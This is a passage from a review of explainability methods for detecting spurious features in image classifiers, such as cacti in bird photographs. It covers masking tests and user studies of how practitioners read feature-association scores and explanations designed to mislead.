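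*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SPIRE, a method that works with real objects and needs a dataset in which someone has outlined them pixel by pixel. In one case, the classifier is supposed to detect tennis rackets, and the suspected spurious feature is a person. The images fall into four groups: those with both, only a racket, only a person, or neither. SPIRE hides the people in the images that have both and counts how often the prediction for "tennis racket" changes, which it did 63% of the time.

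This figure is much easier to interpret than a V. It means that hiding the people changes the answer in nearly two thirds of the cases. A practitioner can compare it with the figure for another object or another version of the model. SPIRE also retrains the classifier on edited images, moving pictures between the four groups so that people and rackets are no longer correlated. Plumb and colleagues report that the retrained models were more accurate on data where the spurious pattern doesn't help.

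CoReX, from *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024), masks concepts inside the network, which avoids putting grey patches in the photograph. It combines this masking with rules that can also describe relations between concepts, such as one lying inside another. But the part of a network that represents one concept may represent others too. If a filter responds to both cacti and fence posts, masking it removes both, and a change in the prediction doesn't show which of them mattered.

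The blurring test by Vasu and colleagues also alters the images, and it found that the bed alone was enough for the network to recognize 26% of the bedroom images. To learn whether the network *needs* the bed, we would have to blur the bed and leave everything else unchanged. The bed can easily be enough in an image without being needed, because the wardrobe and the lamp may also be enough.

SECA and POEM already collect boxes or outlines around the features, which are most of what such a test needs. Soilis says that annotating 300 pictures took three to five hours. With the annotations in hand, someone could cover each cactus, rerun the classifier and report the share of changed predictions alongside V. This would take at most 300 extra predictions per feature, which is very little work compared with the annotation.

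Masking would need more accurate boxes, though. Balayn and colleagues found that crowd workers often failed to enclose a whole area, but considered this harmless because SECA uses only the names. In masking, a box that misses half the cactus leaves the other half visible to the network, and one that is too large also covers the sand. POEM's outlines should follow the objects more closely.

### When an edit changes too much

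A patch that covers a feature may itself change the prediction, as may the pictures that Anchors pastes in. A patch that follows the outline of a cactus exactly also preserves the cactus's shape.

A simple control is to cover an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. Suppose covering the cactus changes 18 of 122 predictions, and covering an equal area of sky changes 15. Then most of the effect comes from covering part of the image, and there is little reason to attribute it to the cactus. If covering the sky changes only one prediction, the result is much stronger evidence that the model relies on the cactus.

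Another option is to remove features from the training pictures as well. Soilis describes an approach by Hooker and colleagues, who remove the pixels that a saliency method ranks as important, retrain the network and check whether its accuracy falls. After retraining, pictures with such gaps are no longer unlike the training data, but the new network may learn to use features that the old one ignored. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the missing pixels held useful information, but not necessarily that the original network used them.

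Generative editing produces more natural pictures, but it can't always change one feature without changing others. For example, shortening long hair in a realistic picture must uncover the neck and probably the ears. In the pedestrian pictures, Soilis found that a visible ear (V = 0.24) and a visible neck (V = 0.21) were associated with men, which he explains by women's long hair covering both.

If shortening a person's hair in an image changes the prediction from "female" to "male", the network may have reacted to the hair, or to the neck or ears that the edit exposes. Covering the neck with a scarf would help to separate these possibilities, but the network could also react to the scarf. No single edit isolates hair length, because in real people the features depend on each other physically. The best available test is to try several edits with different side effects and see whether their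 results agree.

### When a removed feature has a substitute

A prediction can also stay the same even though the network uses the feature. Suppose the classifier in the example of the 400 photographs instead predicts gila woodpecker if there is sand *or* a cactus. It then also predicts woodpecker for the 14 pictures with a cactus but no sand.

| Edit | Pictures edited | Predictions that change |
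|---|---|---|
| remove only the cactus | 122 | 14 |
| remove only the sand | 120 | 12 |
| remove both, where both are present | 108 | 108 |
| add a cactus where there is neither | 266 | 266 |

A cactus in any picture is enough to make the classifier predict "woodpecker", yet removing cacti changes only 11% of the predictions. Someone who tests only removal may therefore conclude that the classifier hardly uses cacti. In the 108 pictures with both cacti and sand, either feature is enough for the prediction, so removing just one has no effect. If cacti and sand always appeared together, removing just one would never change a prediction.

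For this classifier, adding the feature reveals reliance that removing it misses, but for others the reverse is true. If the rule were "sand *and* a cactus", adding a cactus to a picture without sand would not change the prediction, while removing it from any of the 108 pictures with both would. A test of reliance should therefore include both adding and removing the feature and, where two features often occur together, should also remove them together. The scores can help to choose these pairs, since features that substitute for one another will often both have a high V.

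For real networks, it also helps to record the value computed for the class, not just the predicted class. If removing the cactus lowers the value for "gila woodpecker" from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction stays the same, but the network has responded to the change. In another photograph, a drop of that size may change the prediction.

An average over many pictures can also hide reliance. In the earlier example, where the classifier predicts A if a picture contains a square or a dot but not both, adding a square turns half of the predictions from B to A and the other half from A to B. The average effect is zero, although the square changes every prediction. Counting the changed predictions, as SPIRE does, avoids this problem. The causal concept effect is an average, so a value near zero can mean either that the feature has no effect or that it has opposite effects in different pictures.

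## How practitioners read and misread the scores

High scores are a problem only if people read too much into them. The main evidence on whether they do comes from the bird study, in which Balayn and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with support, precision and class typicality scores.

### A classifier with planted faults

Each participant took over a project from an imaginary intern, who had collected bird photographs from the web and trained a convolutional network to recognise ten species. A company wanted to offer the classifier to birdwatchers, and the participants had to decide whether it was ready and, if not, what to fix. They thought aloud as they worked. Six had built at most one image model, five had up to four years of experience with such models, and seven had more.

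The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the classifier would learn the wrong things. These are four of the planted faults:

| Species | Feature the classifier learned | Problem | Visible in the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gila woodpecker | cactus | not part of the bird | yes, some test photographs have no cactus |
| hooded merganser | water | not part of the bird | no, the test photographs show water too |
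| pine grosbeak | red | only the males are red | yes, yellow females get the wrong label |
| monk parakeet | green | too simple | no, green is enough to tell it from the other species |

The interface showed six scores, three for a feature across all predictions and three for a feature paired with one predicted class. It displayed them as bars because practitioners had found the numbers in earlier designs hard to use. Participants could also open the photographs and their saliency maps, a table showing which species the classifier confused, and a page of expert notes on each bird.

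### What the participants found

A participant got one point for identifying a fault and a sensible remedy, and half a point for describing the fault well without a remedy. The average score was 3.5, and the highest, from the experienced participants, was 7. Balayn and colleagues count two thirds of the participants as successful, but don't give a threshold for success. If that means 12 of 18, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 44% to 84%.

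Three of the seven most experienced participants found fewer than two faults each, and the plots leave them out. They didn't want to look for faults in a model's features, and one cared only about unanticipated kinds of error. It is unclear whether the average of 3.5 includes these three. If it doesn't, the average for all 18 participants is at most about 3.2.

The participants first explored on their own, and then the researchers discussed four specific failures with them. Hardly anyone thought to look for faults behind *correct* predictions until a researcher prompted them. Someone working alone with the same interface would probably find fewer faults.

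Still, the scores were useful. Five participants went through the list of features for the whole dataset and quickly questioned the cactus and the water. They also noticed how many features were colours, although a bird classifier should use shapes as well. A list makes such problems easy to spot, because "water" appears next to "hooded merganser" even if the classifier gets every merganser right. With saliency maps alone, someone would have to open the merganser pictures to notice the water, and they would have little reason to do that for a species the classifier identifies correctly.

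Participants also used the scores to shorten the list. To find frequent features, some sorted by typicality and filtered out those with low support. This is a good way to find suspicious features, because it picks out those that set species apart and aren't rare, such as the cactus. But it doesn't put the most frequent features first. Wings, which the model uses for every species, would come last.

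Participants often proposed specific remedies. Five suggested adding classes, for example splitting the pine grosbeak into red males and yellow females. Balayn and colleagues found the remedies more precise than those from their earlier interviews, in which practitioners had fewer explanations to work with.

### Striking features in very few images

Some participants misread the lists by picking out an interesting feature with very low support and taking it to be representative. Balayn and colleagues don't report how many people did this or which score caught their attention.

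The mistake is easy to make because a precision bar at 100% looks the same whether it is based on 4 photographs or 400. Readers can see from the support bar that a feature like the feeder is rare, but only if they look at both bars together.

Filtering by support helps only the practitioners who remember to do it. A safer design would print the number of images on each bar, so that a score of 100% based on four images doesn't look like a strong result.

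### Features that separate only two species

Most participants preferred to compare two species at a time, usually a pair that the classifier confused. Balayn and colleagues warn that people may wrongly assume that a feature that separates one pair is important overall, since class typicality depends on the classes compared. They present this as a risk and don't say how often it happened.

Only one participant, who had moderate experience, recognised the problem. Knowing about it made that person keep worrying that fixing one confusion would create another, so they gained little from the explanations.

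A warning alone might therefore do as much harm as good. Showing the typicality for the pair and for all ten species side by side would help more. Balayn and colleagues similarly suggest letting users switch quickly between the two views.

### Species the classifier gets right

Participants usually started from the confusion table and chose a species with low accuracy or a pair that the model often confused. They often forgot that high accuracy on a species could depend on a bad feature. Some found such features by accident, because the page for a confused pair also showed correct predictions with saliency maps that highlighted something odd.

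Precision can't correct this habit, because a spurious feature like water can also have high precision. Some participants sorted features by the number of wrong predictions, which would rank water even lower.

Some participants made a related mistake with the saliency maps, assuming that features highlighted in correctly classified pictures must be sensible and that features in misclassified pictures must be bad. They reconsidered after the researchers warned them. The words "led to a correct prediction" in the interface's definition of precision encourage the same assumption.

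### Early ideas that went untested

One participant looked at a few images and decided that the model had a colour bias for most species. The participant then looked at pictures of other species, took them as confirmation, and stopped searching. Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

The idea was partly right, since two of the planted faults involve colour, but it was too vague to act on. The pine grosbeak needs training photographs of yellow females, which won't help with the parakeet. Association scores can make a vague idea look well supported. Red is associated with the predicted class "pine grosbeak", and green with "monk parakeet", so almost any colour the participant checked would have seemed to confirm the idea. Looking at the yellow grosbeaks would have been more informative.

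Other participants drew a wrong conclusion about a feature from very few images and then proposed the wrong remedy. They said the scores for the whole dataset could have prevented this, and they are probably right, because support shows whether a feature seen in three photographs is also common in the rest.

Some participants ran two queries that differed by a single feature, to see how much that feature affected the predictions. This comparison can't measure the feature's effect, because the photographs also differ in other ways, though Balayn and colleagues describe it as useful. In the earlier interviews, a few practitioners had wanted to know what the model would predict if the cactus were removed from the image. The researchers considered such edits too complex to build and offered text queries instead, so practitioners couldn't use the interface to find out.

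Few participants doubted the explanations themselves. Four questioned whether the global explanations were faithful to the model. One concern was that naming the highlighted pixels doesn't show whether the model responds to their colour, texture or shape. Two participants asked how the saliency maps were computed, and nobody suggested that the maps might be noisy.

### No group without the scores

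The study's biggest limitation is that every group saw the photographs, the table of confusions and all the scores. We therefore can't tell how many of the 3.5 faults people would have found without any scores, or whether typicality misleads more people than precision does.

Balayn and colleagues compare the results with their earlier interviews, where most practitioners never tested their ideas. But those interviews were about recognising scenes rather than birds, and they used mock-ups instead of a working tool. The scores, the easy access to photographs or the full hour practitioners had could each explain the extra testing in the bird study.

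The participants were also new to birds, so they found the lists of words hard to interpret. All but one preferred pictures to text. The expert notes helped, but participants used them unevenly. Two who correctly worked out how gila and hairy woodpeckers differ never opened the notes on pine grosbeaks, so they missed that males and females have different colours. An ornithologist would already know this, and might also see immediately that a listed feature makes no sense.

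The study included only 18 people, some from the researchers' own networks, and ten species, so it is useful for identifying kinds of mistake but can't show how common they are. Measuring how common they are requires experiments in which different groups see different explanations, and the closest existing experiments don't use these scores.

### Accurate rules that leave out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when rules imitate a model almost perfectly but don't mention the features it uses. They trained a model on records of about 32,000 defendants in the United States, with 37 features each, to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit a new crime.

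The researchers first asked 47 law students which of these features such a model should and shouldn't use. Race and gender topped the list of features it shouldn't use, while earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court topped the list of those it should. The researchers then built a classifier that uses race and gender and ignores both of the features the students most wanted. They also produced three sets of rules that describe the classifier, each with a different choice of features.

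The classifier is a short set of rules, so the researchers could show it to people directly and measure how much they trusted it. They randomly assigned each of 41 students to see either the classifier or one of the three descriptions, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the classifier | Students who would deploy it |
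|---|---|---|---|---|
| the classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| first description | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| second description | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| third description | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but if the lowest and highest figures stand for 1 of 11 and 8 of 9 students, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The researchers had told all the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but this evidently did little to prevent misreadings. In explaining their answers, the students mostly referred to whether race and gender appeared.

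The descriptions can be accurate because other features stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for an extreme case with two features that always have the same value. The model looks at one, the explanation mentions only the other, and they agree on every input. In the bird study, a rule about the woodpecker's brown body could similarly have a confidence near 100% while the classifier looked only at the cactus. (Some of the agreement may also come cheaply. The classifier and the third description both answer "not risky" by default, and two sets of rules will often agree if they usually give the same answer.)

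Unlike in the bird study, the researchers in this experiment wrote their rules to deceive, the data were tables instead of pictures, and race is a feature that everyone knows to look for. SECA and POEM are not designed to deceive, but their cut-offs and vocabularies also leave features out. A practitioner who finds only beaks and feathers on the list may be reassured, as the law students were, even though the cactus is missing for a technical reason.

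The six remaining students could explore different explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treats people of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample. Interactive exploration also depends on knowing what to ask, and a programmer new to birds may not think to ask about cacti as readily as a law student would think to ask about race.

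### People with and without a warning

Two studies tested whether people who are given explanations notice a planted fault in dog-breed classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells such classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

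With three kinds of saliency map, the normal model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3, and a model that had learned to use the background got 2, 2 and 3. Most people who rated the second model said that the map didn't highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The practitioners in the bird study also began with the visible errors.

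Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the predictions because they could judge dog breeds for themselves. Someone who can't tell a hairy woodpecker from a downy one might pay more attention to the explanation, which could help or mislead them.

Two years later, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reported a larger study of 200 people alongside its tests on models. About half of the people had trained a model before, and only some learned in advance that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps (the kind that SECA uses), TCAV scores for named features, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. The table gives their median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5.

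| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, and that only TCAV was effective with one. This is a little harsh, because the explanations did make people more cautious. Without a warning, people who saw no explanation rated the faulty model as highly as the normal one, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it a point lower. But that lower rating, a 3, means undecided, and an undecided tester may well let a faulty model through.

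When TCAV came with a warning, the median for the faulty model fell to 2 and the median for the normal model fell to 3, so the gap between them was still one point. The warning may have made people stricter in general instead of better at telling the two models apart.

Of these methods, TCAV is the closest to the scores in the bird study, since both attach numbers to named features. However, TCAV only scores features that somebody has chosen in advance. SECA doesn't require this, so its users have a better chance of finding something they hadn't thought of, like the five participants who questioned the cactus and the water.

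### Too many features

Some participants in the bird study felt overwhelmed at first, partly because there were so many explanations. With ten species, a single feature has three overall scores and up to thirty class scores.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how the number of features in an explanation affects the people who use it. In their online experiment with 125 participants, the explanation for each class was a list of features with positive or negative weights. People ticked the features they saw in a photograph, the interface added up the weights, and people guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class and no features.

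| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of present features that people ticked | Correct class, going by the ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 features | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 features | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 features | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |

People with example pictures guessed correctly 60.0% of the time and needed only 11.6 seconds, so the features gave them little or no advantage.

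The scores in the last column are worse than they look, because anyone who ticked every feature correctly would have scored 100%. The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation gives the model's actual prediction when all the features are ticked correctly. The missing third or so is entirely due to people overlooking features or seeing ones that weren't there.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 features, mostly because of what participants said they preferred. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 features and shown how accurate each was, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Performance did not drop suddenly at 32. Recognition had already fallen most of the way by 16, and the accuracy of the ticks hardly changed.

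The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers might accept longer lists in return for more accuracy. Users of SECA or POEM also don't have to tick features themselves, because annotators or software have already done so, but they still have to read the list. POEM's ten features are well within the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, while the 78 in SECA's table for women and men are more than twice that limit, even before SECA combines them.

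### No recent test of the scores

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested support, precision or class typicality, or rules presented with these scores. Balayn's group later studied how practitioners handle failures more generally, in *Faulty or Ready?* (2023). The evidence on how people read the scores is therefore several years old, and none of it covers people who check the multimodal models that now also classify images.

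In a simple experiment, participants could all check the same classifier, with one group seeing only support, one only precision, one only typicality and one no scores. The listed features should include some that correlate with a predicted class but that the classifier demonstrably ignores. The researchers could then count how often each group blames one of these features for the classifier's behaviour. Nobody seems to have measured this so far.
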